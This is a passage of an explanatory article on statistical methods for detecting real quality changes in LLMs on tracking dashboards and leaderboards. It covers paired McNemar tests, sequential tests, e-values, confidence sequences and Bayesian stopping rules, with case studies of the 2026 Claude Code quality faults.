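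AI Stupid Level chose its tolerance and thresholds by trying many values on its own score history, looking for ones that raised no alarms during ordinary fluctuation but still caught real shifts. This is a sensible way to start, but it makes the detectors look better on that history than they will on new data, because the site selected values that happened to fit it. The site also had to decide which past movements were real. If it mistook a small real decline for ordinary fluctuation, the chosen threshold will tend to miss similar declines in the future. The site publishes measured false-alarm rates, which are most informative when they come from scores recorded after it fixed the thresholds.

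On 8 November 2026 all 75 detectors were active and none had fired. There could still be frequent false alarms at other times, or small declines that the detectors missed. Free account holders can also get a cruder alarm, an email when a model's coding score is five points lower than a week earlier. If the daily noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, an unchanged model meets that condition on about one day in eight.

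The hourly canary involves far more tests. If the site checks two windows for each of 25 models every hour, it makes 1,200 comparisons a day. At p < 0.01 that would be up to 12 false alarms a day, but neighbouring windows share most of their data, so the alarms would come in clusters, and the 12-point minimum removes many of them. The problems also seem to be easy. The site tested the canary by inserting an artificial fall from 100 to 50 into its records, and the canary detected it all 22 times, with a median delay of four hours. A model that normally scores 100 produces hardly any noise, so it causes few false alarms. Problems that easy will also not reveal a slight decline, which the site says the canary is not meant to detect.

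### Comparing answers task by task

MarginLab's test compares two averages, which wastes information when both come from the same tasks. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a more sensitive method, developed at Amazon. It tests whether a cheaper way of running a model, such as using less precise numbers, also makes the model less accurate.

Their method adapts a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. It ignores every task on which the two versions agree. Let b be the number of tasks that the original version solves and the new one fails, and c the number that the new version solves and the original fails. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of at least b heads.

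In one comparison, the team stored a small Llama model's working memory at lower precision and asked both versions 25,282 questions. The lower-precision version got 1,241 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 1,042 right that the original had got wrong. The net loss of 199 questions is a drop of only 0.79 percentage points, but a split this uneven would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. If the team had treated the two scores as independent, the standard error would have been 0.44 points instead of 0.19, and the drop would not have been significant in an ordinary two-sided test.

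| Model and change | Answers that flipped | Change in accuracy | p-value, all questions pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same command run again | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, different hardware | 2.7% | +0.14 points | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit working memory | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 points | Practically 0 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit working memory | 4.2% | −0.29 points | 0.025 |

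Four changes that in theory make no difference, including running the same command again, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of the answers. The test correctly flagged none of them, but it did flag all three models with 4-bit weights. One of these models fell from 57% to 18%, which Kübler and colleagues traced to a probable bug in the software that served the model.

They also report that the method can detect a drop of just 0.3 points, but that claim rests on the last row of the table, where the evidence is weakest. The team tried 13 changes that could have harmed a model and applied three versions of the test to each, counting a change as harmful if any version gave p < 0.05. They calculate that this rule can produce false positives in up to 15% of comparisons. A p-value of 0.025 is not strong evidence after that many attempts, whereas the result for the 0.79-point drop would remain significant after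 any reasonable correction.

The paired test also suggests which tasks a tracker should use. Tasks that a model always solves or always fails cost money to run but don't help detect small changes. Kübler and colleagues ran one benchmark ten times and dropped the questions whose result never changed. This removed almost half the questions but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 flips in a later comparison.

Outside trackers cannot copy the method completely. Amazon had both versions of each model and could run them side by side on as many questions as it liked. Once a provider replaces a hosted model, an outsider has only the old version's saved answers. A tracker could still compare each task with its own past results, but if it ran the paired test every night, false alarms would accumulate again.

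### The drop of January 2026

In late January 2026, a Hacker News user wrote that MarginLab's tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. The thread drew hundreds of comments, many from people who felt Claude Code had got worse. A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied that the company had introduced a harness fault on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. Many readers could reasonably have taken this to confirm the tracker's result.

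A two-day fault is too short to explain the 4-point drop in the monthly average. Two days are one-fifteenth of the 30-day window, and the normal pass rate is about 55%, so even if Claude Code had failed every task on both days, the average would have fallen by only 3.7 points.

The published chart began on 8 January, so the "month" may have covered only 22 days. In that case, the fault would have needed to lower the score by 44 points on each of two days, or by 29 points a day if it affected the runs on all three dates. One commenter quoted a fall from 58% to 50%, but an 8-point loss on two or three of 22 days lowers the average by about 1 point at most.

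That leaves about 3 points unexplained, and whether they could be due to chance depends on the baseline. MarginLab's threshold accounts for noise in the recent scores but treats the baseline as exact, which several commenters objected to. Suppose the baseline and the later average each came from 1,100 tasks. If each result were as noisy as a coin flip, a 4-point drop would have a p-value of 0.06, which is not significant. With the lower noise of a fixed task set, the p-value would be about 0.001. A baseline from fewer tasks, or from an unusually good week, would weaken the evidence in both cases.

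The drop may therefore have been partly real, but the two-day fault was at most a minor cause. New releases of Claude Code during the month could have contributed, since MarginLab always installs the latest version. Most readers also learned of the case from a post about a result that had already crossed the threshold, which makes a false alarm more likely.

### The faults of March and April 2026

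In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code had in fact become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate causes:

| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Less thinking before each answer |
| Memory bug | 26 March to 10 April | In sessions idle for over an hour, loss of earlier reasoning on every later turn |
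| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic had started investigating users' complaints in early March, but at first it could not tell them apart from normal variation in feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. It had tested the instruction to write shorter replies for several weeks without seeing a decline. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed the 3% drop.

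The 3% figure may be somewhat exaggerated, because Anthropic found it by searching several evaluations and removing lines of the prompt one at a time. But it appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so it is less likely to be pure chance.

Detecting a drop of 3 percentage points takes far more than 50 tasks. An 80% chance of detecting it at p < 0.05 requires about 7.85 × V / 0.03² tasks, where V is the variance contributed by each task. V is 0.25 with coin-flip noise and a pass rate of 55%, or 0.084 with the lower noise estimated for a fixed task set. V doubles if the baseline is itself an average over the same number of tasks.

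| Noise and baseline | Tasks needed after the change | Days at 50 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip noise, exact baseline | 2,160 | 43 |
| Coin-flip noise, baseline from equally many tasks | 4,320 | 86 |
| Fixed-task noise, exact baseline | 730 | 15 |
| Fixed-task noise, baseline from equally many tasks | 1,470 | 29 |

The number of tasks needed depends on how many results flip, so no single number suits every model and benchmark, as Kübler et al. point out. The fixed-task rows correspond to flips on about 17% of tasks, more than the 1.3% Kübler et al. saw when they ran a Llama model twice.

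The instruction on shorter replies was in place for four days, long enough for MarginLab to run 200 tasks. Even with an exact baseline, the chance of detecting a 3-point drop in 200 tasks is about 13% with coin-flip noise, and 31% with fixed-task noise and a threshold set for that noise. Anthropic also introduced the instruction on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a tracker that switched to the new model would have measured both changes at once. No one outside Anthropic knew how Opus 4.7 would have scored without the instruction. If the new model was better at the tasks, the improvement could have hidden a 3-point loss.

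The lower reasoning effort lasted much longer, about 34 days or 1,700 tasks. A tracker that did not override the default setting and had an exact baseline could probably have detected a loss of 2 to 3.5 points, depending on the noise. Anthropic's own tests had shown only a slight loss, so even this tracker may have missed it. Running more tasks would hardly help detect the memory bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. A benchmark that works through each task without a break never triggers it.

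AI Stupid Level could not have detected any of the three, however many tasks it ran, because it tests models through each provider's API, and Anthropic found that its own API was unaffected. The tracker would have been correct to show no alarms for the models, but a Claude Code user who saw this could easily have mistakenly concluded that nothing was wrong.

In the January discussion, Press had recommended running 300 tasks five to ten times a day. Those 1,500 to 3,000 daily results would be enough to detect a 3-point drop within a day or two if the baseline were well established. MarginLab's maker estimated that its 50 daily tasks would cost $100 to $150 at standard prices, although a flat-rate subscription made them much cheaper. At standard prices, Press's plan would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. A provider can afford that more easily than a small independent tracker, and Anthropic now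 promises to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

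## Statistical methods that allow continuous looking

Some statistical methods let a maintainer check the results every day and still keep the false positive rate at or below 5%. They all require stronger evidence than an ordinary test on the same data. The maintainer must choose in advance a schedule of looks and a final day for the simplest methods, but only a hypothesis and a rule for betting against it for the most general ones.

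### Sharing the 5% among planned looks

Group-sequential designs come from clinical trials. The analyst fixes the number of looks beforehand and uses a stricter threshold at each one, so that the chance of at least one false positive across all looks is 5%. Suppose the maintainer in the running example plans to compare the two models on days 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30. Testing at p < 0.05 each time would give an overall false positive rate of 14%. Pocock's 1977 rule uses the same lowered threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 rule starts with an extremely strict threshold and loosens it at later looks.

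| Day | Pocock threshold | Gap needed (points) | O'Brien-Fleming threshold | Gap needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | p < 0.016 | 5.6 | p < 0.000005 | 10.5 |
| 12 | p < 0.016 | 3.9 | p < 0.0013 | 5.3 |
| 18 | p < 0.016 | 3.2 | p < 0.008 | 3.5 |
| 24 | p < 0.016 | 2.8 | p < 0.023 | 2.6 |
| 30 | p < 0.016 | 2.5 | p < 0.041 | 2.1 |

Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, the final threshold is close to 0.05. A test that runs to the end needs at most 3% more conversations than a single test to have the same 80% chance of detecting a given gap. Pocock's rule needs up to 23% more, but it stops sooner when the gap is large.

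Both rules assume equally spaced looks. Lan and DeMets removed this restriction in 1983 with alpha spending, which limits how much of the 5% false positive rate the analyst can use by each point in data collection. If t is the share of the planned data collected so far, a limit similar to Pocock's is 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t). The maintainer can then use a total of 1.5 percentage points by day 6 and 2.6 by day 12. An extra look on day 3 could use 0.8 points, which leaves less for day 6. The maintainer may move looks for practical reasons, but not because the results look interesting. Calculating t also requires a fixed final amount of data, so the method does not suit a dashboard without a planned end.

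### Wald's ratio test and its mixture version

Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, needs no schedule. The analyst chooses two possible abandonment rates and, after each conversation, calculates how much more probable the results so far are under one than under the other. Suppose the two rates are 20% and 30% for model A alone. An abandoned answer is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 times as probable under the higher rate, and a kept answer is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 times as probable. The analyst multiplies these factors together as the conversations come in.

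For a 5% chance of wrongly choosing 30% and a 20% chance of wrongly choosing 20%, Wald's test stops in favour of 30% when the product reaches 0.8/0.05 = 16, and in favour of 20% when it falls to 0.2/0.95 = 0.21. By Wald's approximation, this takes an average of 52 conversations if the true rate is 20% and 68 if it is 30%. A one-sided test with a fixed sample and the same error rates takes 109. An appendix to *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses Wald's test to estimate how much text is needed to tell which of two language models predicts that text better.

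The weakness of the test is that the analyst must guess the alternative. If the true rate is 24%, the product tends to shrink, and the test will usually settle on 20%. The mixture version avoids the guess by averaging the ratio over many alternatives. If every rate from 0% to 100% gets equal weight, the average after n conversations is

1 / ((n + 1) × P),

where P is the ordinary binomial probability of exactly the observed count if the true rate is 20%. With 33 abandoned answers in 100 conversations the result is about 12, and with 34 it is about 25. If the alarm threshold is 20, the mixture therefore requires 34 abandoned answers in 100, compared with 31 for the version that bets everything on 30% and 28 for a single planned one-sided test. In return, the mixture would eventually detect a true rate of 24%, after roughly 1,300 conversations. The method that Johari and colleagues developed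 for Optimizely is a mixture test of this kind.

### E-values and a bet worked by hand

The product in Wald's test is also a simple example of an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) uses the term e-process for a series of e-values that an analyst can follow over time. An e-process is easiest to understand as a gambler's capital.

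The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against the hypothesis that model A abandons 20% of its correct answers. Before each conversation, the gambler stakes one-eighth of the current capital on the model abandoning its correct answer. Fair odds for a 20% chance are 4 to 1, so a win adds four-eighths of the capital, multiplying it by 1.5. A loss multiplies it by 0.875. If the true rate is 20%, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the gambler's expected capital stays the same.

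| Conversation | Model's answer | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept | 0.875 | 0.88 |
| 2 | Abandoned | 1.5 | 1.31 |
| 3 | Kept | 0.875 | 1.15 |
| 4 | Abandoned | 1.5 | 1.72 |
| 5 | Abandoned | 1.5 | 2.58 |
| 6 | Kept | 0.875 | 2.26 |
| 7 | Abandoned | 1.5 | 3.39 |
| 8 | Kept | 0.875 | 2.97 |
| 9 | Kept | 0.875 | 2.60 |
| 10 | Abandoned | 1.5 | 3.89 |

The model has abandoned five of its first ten answers. An ordinary one-sided test planned for exactly ten conversations would give p = 0.03. The gambler has only 3.9 units and needs 20 for an alarm, which would take eight conversations even if the model abandoned every answer from the start. Since the true rate is 20%, the high rate so far is unlikely to last. If the model abandons 7 of the next 40 answers, the capital falls to 0.8. If it has abandoned 20 answers after 100 conversations, the capital is 0.08.

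The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality, published in 1939. If a gambler's capital starts at 1, never becomes negative and cannot grow on average, the probability that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c. For c = 20 the argument takes four steps:

1. Let the gambler stop as soon as the capital reaches 20, or after conversation N if it has not done so by then.
2. Every bet is fair, so the average capital at the stopping time is still 1. No rule for stopping that relies only on past results can change this.
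3. Let P be the probability that the capital reaches 20. Those cases contribute at least 20 × P to the average, and the others contribute at least zero.
4. Therefore 20 × P is at most 1, and P is at most 5%.

The bound is the same for every N, so it also holds for a dashboard that runs forever, and it holds under any stopping rule. A maintainer might stop because money runs out or a journalist asks about the results, but can raise a false alarm only if the capital has reached 20, and the 5% bound covers the chance of that happening at any time.

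The actual error rate is usually lower, partly because the capital exceeds 20 when it crosses the threshold rather than equalling it exactly. In the simulation with 100 looks, Patra and Jha found a false positive rate of 2.2% for an e-value, compared with 37.6% for ordinary tests.

The size of the stake affects how quickly a real difference is detected, but not the guarantee. Polson and colleagues prove for likelihood ratios that the average wait for an alarm is close to ln(20) divided by the average logarithmic growth per observation. If the true rate is 30%, that is 3.00/0.028, or about 106 conversations, roughly one day of the dashboard's data. The gambler may change the stake between conversations, for example by replacing 30% with an estimate from earlier ones, as long as each stake is set before the result it is bet on is known.

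### Betting on the gap between models

Dashboards usually compare models. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, describe a bet for this purpose. Both models receive the same question, and a gambler bets that A gives in at a higher rate than B. The gambler's capital is multiplied by 1 + λ if only A gives in and by 1 − λ if only B does. It stays the same if both or neither give in. The best λ depends on the unknown gap between the two rates, so they average the capital of five gamblers, with λ from 0.03 to 0.5.

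On the Tuesday in the running example, A abandoned 26 answers and B abandoned 14, which gave p = 0.03. If both abandoned their answers on the same four questions, A alone did so on 22 questions and B alone on 10. The five gamblers then have an average of 4.3 units. The maintainer would need an average of 20 to announce that A is worse, or 40 if a second set of gamblers is betting on B.

Ten models form 90 ordered pairs, so a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for each comparison from 20 to 1,800. Because capital grows exponentially when a gap is real, and ln(1,800) is about 2.5 times ln(20), each comparison needs only about 2.5 times as much data.

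Khosravi and Huo test complete rankings, which can sometimes work better. Their method starts with every possible ordering of the models, including ties. For each ordering, it averages the capital from all the bets that should fail if that ordering is correct, and it discards the ordering when the average reaches 20. It reports only what the remaining orderings have in common. Because the method uses an average, the guarantee holds even though all the models answer the same questions. Three models have 13 possible orderings, but eight have 545,835, so larger leaderboards need a shortcut.

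### Confidence sequences for a public page

A dashboard can show a confidence sequence, which most readers would find easier to interpret than a gambler's capital. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals constructed so that, with a stated probability, every interval contains the true value. To construct it, the analyst runs a separate bet against every candidate value of the gap. Each day's interval contains the candidates against which no gambler has reached 20 times the starting capital. The true gap is excluded only if the gambler betting against it reaches that threshold, which has a probability of at most 5% over the whole life of the dashboard.

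With ordinary 95% intervals, the chance that at least one of 30 daily intervals misses the true gap is about 28%. A 95% confidence sequence keeps the chance of any miss, across all days, to at most 5%. This limit holds whichever days readers choose to look at or quote the page, and whatever their reasons.

Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, traces the idea back to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967 and Robbins in 1970. A convenient formula from this tradition, which averages over normally distributed alternatives, gives the interval after n conversations per model as

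observed gap ± (σ/n) × √((n + r) × ln((n + r) / (r × α²))).

Here α is 0.05, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between two single conversations, about 0.57 in the running example. The positive number r sets the sample size at which the interval is tightest, and the maintainer must choose it before seeing any data. The formula uses a normal approximation, so it is less reliable in the first few dozen conversations.

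| Conversations per model | Ordinary interval (points) | Confidence sequence, r = 100 (points) | Extra width, r = 10 | Extra width, r = 100 | Extra width, r = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±11.1 | ±20.7 | 55% | 87% | 184% |
| 1,000 | ±3.5 | ±5.4 | 67% | 55% | 62% |
| 3,000 | ±2.0 | ±3.2 | 75% | 59% | 55% |

With r = 100, the confidence sequence needs about 2,500 conversations to become as narrow as an ordinary interval is after 1,000. Continuous looking therefore increases the required sample size far more than five planned looks do. A group-sequential design is the better choice for a maintainer who knows when the test will end and can accept weekly decisions.

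For a single model's rate, the mixture formula gives an exact interval without the normal approximation. The analyst substitutes each possible rate for the 20% in the formula and keeps the rates that give a result below 20. After 100 conversations with 20 abandoned answers, the interval runs from about 9% to 35%, compared with 12% to 28% for an ordinary interval.

Stopping on significance exaggerates the observed gap, and a confidence sequence makes this worse because its threshold is stricter. A difference published on day 10 must exceed 5.4 points instead of 3.5. The sequence's interval remains valid, so a dashboard should display it more prominently than the observed gap.

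### What the methods have saved in model evaluation

AI evaluation researchers have been drawn to these methods mainly because they lower costs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which argues for a Bayesian stopping rule, calculates that testing one model on 200 tasks, with 1,000 questions each and five repetitions, takes a million calls to the model.

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied a Pocock-type group-sequential design to stored results from 206 models that interpret images and text. The full benchmark has about 14,400 questions. They checked each model's score after every 100 questions and stopped when its 95% interval was narrow enough. Reaching an interval of ±2.5 points took 20% of the questions, ±2 points about 30%, and ±1.5 points about half.

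Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs from the top 50 models. When the true gap exceeded 2 points, early stopping usually saved at least 60% of the questions. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full benchmark. The researchers report that their method separated 76% of all pairs and left the rest unresolved even after the full benchmark, while a fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55%. The comparison favors their method, which could use up to twelve times as many questions. They did not correct for comparing many pairs, so the 5% applies to each pair separately.

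Khosravi and Huo corrected for repeated looks. They simulated six equally good models, with 200 looks at 2,000 questions. Ordinary rank intervals, corrected for the number of pairs but not the number of looks, produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for their method. With a single planned look, the ordinary intervals erred in less than 4% of runs, so the repeated looks caused the increase.

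They then replayed the answers of 395 real models in random order. Deciding for every model whether it belonged in the top three on MMLU, a set of exam questions, took 6.2% of the full evaluation. Most of the 395 were far from the top three, which made the task easier. For the twenty highest-scoring models alone, it took 31%. A full ranking of those twenty was harder still, and depended heavily on the benchmark:

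| Benchmark | True orderings established after half the questions | After all questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 99% |
| HellaSwag | 49% | 96% |
| GSM8K | 22% | 96% |
| TruthfulQA | 17% | 82% |
| WinoGrande | 2% | 85% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0% | 82% |

Only one of 900 replays of real data produced a wrong statement, far below the permitted 5%, which suggests that the method is more cautious than necessary.

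In these replays, each model answers each question once, and only the order of the questions is random. When a tracker repeats the same tasks every day, the questions are fixed but the answers vary. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case and tests it on ten open models, with 20 complete runs of each of four benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, 9 of the 20 single-run rankings differed from the ranking based on all 20 runs, always because of three closely matched models. The method settled the order of 41 of the 45 model pairs after two runs, at a 5% error rate for the whole leaderboard. The fastest competing method with the same guarantee needed six runs, or 79,140 queries instead of about 26,000.

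An evaluator can also save effort by choosing the most informative questions. *CELEUS* (2026) reports reaching a target precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than earlier methods. Its method chooses which answers to grade using the model's own outputs and, in some versions, a cheaper model's predictions. The model under test must first answer every question in the pool, so the method reduces only the grading. This is valuable when people do the grading, but much less so when model calls are the main expense.

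Using earlier models' results to choose the next question does not always help. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) compared several rules for doing this. On some synthetic datasets, picking questions at random gave a confidence sequence that was at least as narrow. One reason is that a rule that almost never selects certain questions must give their answers very large weight when it does, which forces the gambler to bet cautiously.

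*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting an auditor search for weak spots, choosing each new case based on all the results so far. The auditor bets against the hypothesis that the system performs adequately in every sizeable group of cases. If that hypothesis is true, no choice of cases can make the bets profitable. In simulations based on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, an auditor who already knew the weak group could expose it after 15 to 25 observations. In these simulations, no method reported a weakness when none existed.

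The team also audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its agreement with human annotators was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement. In the simulations, auditors that followed a fixed plan often passed a faulty system, so passing an audit is weak evidence that a system works unless the auditor is good at finding faults.

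Stopping early therefore saves most when models are far apart, and close models may need almost the full benchmark. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, reaches the same conclusion. The public tends to focus on those close comparisons at the top of a leaderboard.

### Combining topics and combining studies

The running example pools mathematics and history questions, but a maintainer may want separate results for each topic. Hait compares one pooled confidence sequence with a design that keeps a separate sequence for each of J equally weighted topics and adds them up for an overall result. The second design's overall interval is at least √J times as wide, so it needs at least about J times as much data to reach the same conclusion. With four topics and 3,000 conversations per model, the formula above gives an overall interval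 of about ±7.3 points for the second design, compared with ±3.2 for the pooled sequence.

Despite this drawback, the separate design is worth using if readers will want to reweight the topics later or if the topic results matter in themselves. A maintainer who mainly cares about the overall gap can give a pooled sequence an error rate of, say, 4% and divide the remaining 1% among the topics. Pooling is valid only for a stated mix of topics. If the dashboard doubles its share of history questions in the second week, the pooled rate may change even though neither model has. To prevent this, the maintainer must either keep sampling in the original proportions or weight each result to restore them.

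Evidence can also come from several independent dashboards or laboratories. Ter Schure and Grünwald studied the medical equivalent in *Accumulation Bias in Meta-Analysis* (2019). Researchers are more likely to run another trial when the first ones look promising, so the number of trials depends on their results. An ordinary meta-analysis combines the trials as if their number had been fixed, so it no longer has its stated error rate.

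*ALL-IN Meta-Analysis* (2022) combines studies by multiplying their e-values, as a gambler carries winnings from one bet into the next. Suppose three teams test the same hypothesis about model A on separate, independent conversations and obtain e-values of 3, 4 and 2. None of these is strong evidence alone, but their product is 24, which is above an alarm threshold of 20. The product is valid even if the third team started only because the first two results looked interesting.

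However, the product must include every study that began. A fourth team with an e-value of 0.1 would reduce the product to 2.4, and leaving it out would overstate the evidence. Multiplication also requires independent data, or at least bets that remain fair given everything that came before. If the three teams used the same conversations, they could only average their e-values, which gives 3.

### What the guarantee does not cover

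An anytime-valid method protects only against the choice of when to stop, and only for a hypothesis and betting rule fixed in advance. If the maintainer tries five prompt versions, runs a separate bet on each and reports any whose capital reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm can be as high as 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, with independent data. The maintainer could restore the 5% limit by listing all five versions beforehand and averaging their capital, but no calculation can do this for a version that someone thought of after seeing the results.

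Dropped runs can turn a fair bet into a favourable one. Suppose the harness loses a quarter of the conversations in which the model kept its answer, perhaps because they are longer and exceed a time limit. If the model abandoned its answer in 20 of 100 conversations and kept it in 80, only 60 of the 80 remain, and the apparent rate of abandonment rises from 20% to 25%. The gambler who bets on 30% now gains 3% per conversation on average, and a false alarm is certain if the test runs long enough. Losing conversations at random would only slow the test down.

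Conditions that affect many conversations at once cause a similar problem. If the model's rate is 10% on half of all days and 30% on the others, perhaps because of server load, its long-run average is still 20%. But a gambler who bets on each conversation separately would have more than a one-in-four chance of reaching 20 on the first day. In *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, a benchmark of how AI models read financial charts, Ziyao Wang (2026) recommends placing one bet on each independent block of data. On the dashboard, a block would be a whole day. Gao and colleagues warn that two runs with different random seeds are not independent if the runs share a cache or the same state of the provider's servers. They add that nobody can verify independence from the finished table of scores.

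A model that changes during the test creates two difficulties. The pooled rate averages the old and new models, even though users can no longer choose the old one. Evidence collected before the change also delays the alarm. If model A abandons 20% of its answers for 30 days, a gambler who has bet on 30% throughout is left with a capital of about e⁻⁷⁷. If the rate then rises to 30%, the gambler needs about another 28 days to recover the losses and reach a capital of 20.

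Zhou and colleagues deal with late changes by dividing the starting capital among gamblers who begin at different times, which links e-values to change-point detectors. In the running example, the maintainer could plan for 60 days and give a new gambler one-sixtieth of a unit each morning. The gambler who starts on day 31 has no earlier losses, but must multiply that stake by 1,200 to bring the total to 20. At a true rate of 30%, this takes about 250 conversations, or two and a half days. The chance of a false alarm over the 60 days is still at most 5%.

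## Bayesian stopping rules and the dispute over whether stopping matters

Sequential tests and confidence sequences correct for repeated looks at the data by using stricter thresholds or wider intervals. Many Bayesian statisticians consider this unnecessary because they believe the reason for stopping does not affect the evidence in the data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, relies partly on this argument in a tool that ends evaluations early.

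### The stopping rule principle

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before any data come in. Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible value, and rescales the product to add up to 1. The result is the posterior, and a 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of its probability.

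Suppose model A abandons 26 of its first 100 correct answers and the maintainer then stops. If the true rate is θ, that exact sequence of answers has probability θ²⁶(1 − θ)⁷⁴. To account for the stopping, we multiply this by the probability that the maintainer stops here, given the answers so far. That probability is 1 if the plan was to run 100 conversations, or if it was to stop as soon as the rate looked high and it now does. It is ½ if the maintainer tossed a coin. None of these numbers depends on θ, so they cancel when we normalize, and the posterior is the same in all three cases.

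In *The Likelihood Principle*, Berger and Wolpert (1988) use the name "stopping rule principle" for the idea that the reason for stopping should not affect conclusions about an unknown quantity θ. The principle holds only if the reason carries no information about θ beyond what is in the data. A maintainer who stops because of a private tip that model A is faulty breaks this condition.

Ordinary methods depend on the plan for when to stop. If a model abandons 6 of 100 answers, the standard unbiased estimate of its abandonment rate is 6/100 when the maintainer planned to collect 100 answers, but 5/99 when the maintainer planned to stop at the sixth abandoned answer. Bartlett gave these two figures in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the record of a 1959 debate among leading statisticians in London.

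### The case for ignoring the plan

Berger and Wolpert describe a scientist who brings a statistician 100 observations with an average two standard errors from zero. The result is significant if the scientist planned to collect exactly 100. If the scientist would have collected another 100 after a disappointing result, the threshold rises to 2.18 standard errors to allow for two tests, and the result is not significant. The scientist collects the second batch, and the average of all 200 is 2.1 standard errors from zero. This is also below the threshold, although it would have been significant if the scientist had tested the data only once, at the end. If the figure had been 2.2, its significance would depend on whether the scientist would have collected a third batch, which depends on a grant application.

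Berger and Wolpert object to a measure of evidence that changes with plans nobody carried out. They don't blame the statistician, who needs to know those plans to calculate an error rate. They also quote Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who wrote in 1963 that many experimenters would like to continue until they have proved their point, disproved it, or run out of "time, money, or patience". The three held that stopping rules don't affect the evidence. In a passage reproduced in *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), a critical blog post, they applied this principle even to a stopping criterion that the data are certain to meet eventually.

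The argument is appealing for dashboards because outsiders rarely know when a maintainer meant to stop, and many maintainers never had a plan. If the principle is right, a reader needs only the data and a prior.

### How a stopping rule can mislead

In the 1959 debate, the medical statistician Peter Armitage drew the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. If an experimenter deliberately stopped once the data had moved far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that".

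In the running example, suppose the maintainer uses a flat prior, which treats every possible gap between the two models as equally plausible. The 95% credible interval then has practically the same endpoints as the ordinary 95% confidence interval. A maintainer who checks every evening and stops when the interval excludes zero will report a false difference in about 28% of months, the same rate as with p-values, and with unlimited time will always report one. Berger and Wolpert accept this calculation but say the experimenter has misled the analyst only by the standards of someone who cares about error rates.

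Optional stopping can also bias estimates. In another of their examples, adapted here, the maintainer has one conversation with the model and stops if the model abandons its answer, but otherwise has a second conversation and then stops. If the true rate of abandonment is 20%, the average reported rate is 28%.

Critics of the principle conclude that the analysis should account for the stopping rule. According to *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025; QRPs are questionable research practices), the relevant significance level is the probability of a nominally significant result at any look up to the last one. On this view, repeated looks are acceptable if the analyst includes them when calculating that probability.

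Leonard Savage, the principle's best-known defender, answered Armitage with an example about an urn that contains either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. An experimenter who wants to prove that the urn is mostly red draws balls, replacing each one, until the evidence favours red by more than 10 to 1. Each red ball multiplies the odds by 3 and each black ball divides them by 3, so the experimenter needs three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever reaching that lead is only 1 in 27.

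Savage then showed, more generally, that if an unknown value is negative, a determined experimenter has at most a one in ten chance of raising your odds on a positive value tenfold. But this chance is an average over the negative values your prior allows, and Savage conceded that the experimenter will almost certainly succeed if the true value is only slightly below zero. He replied that you had started out very sure that the value was not close to zero. A flat prior makes the same mistake in the running example, since it gives no weight to the possibility that the two models are equal.

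### Two different averages

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, give a short proof that its meaning survives any stopping rule:

1. Collect every possible sequence of results at which the maintainer would stop with a Bayes factor of exactly 10 in favour of a gap.
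2. By definition, each of these sequences is ten times as probable if there is a gap as if there is none.
3. The whole collection is therefore also ten times as probable if there is a gap.
4. If a gap and no gap were equally probable at the start, ten out of eleven such results come from real gaps.

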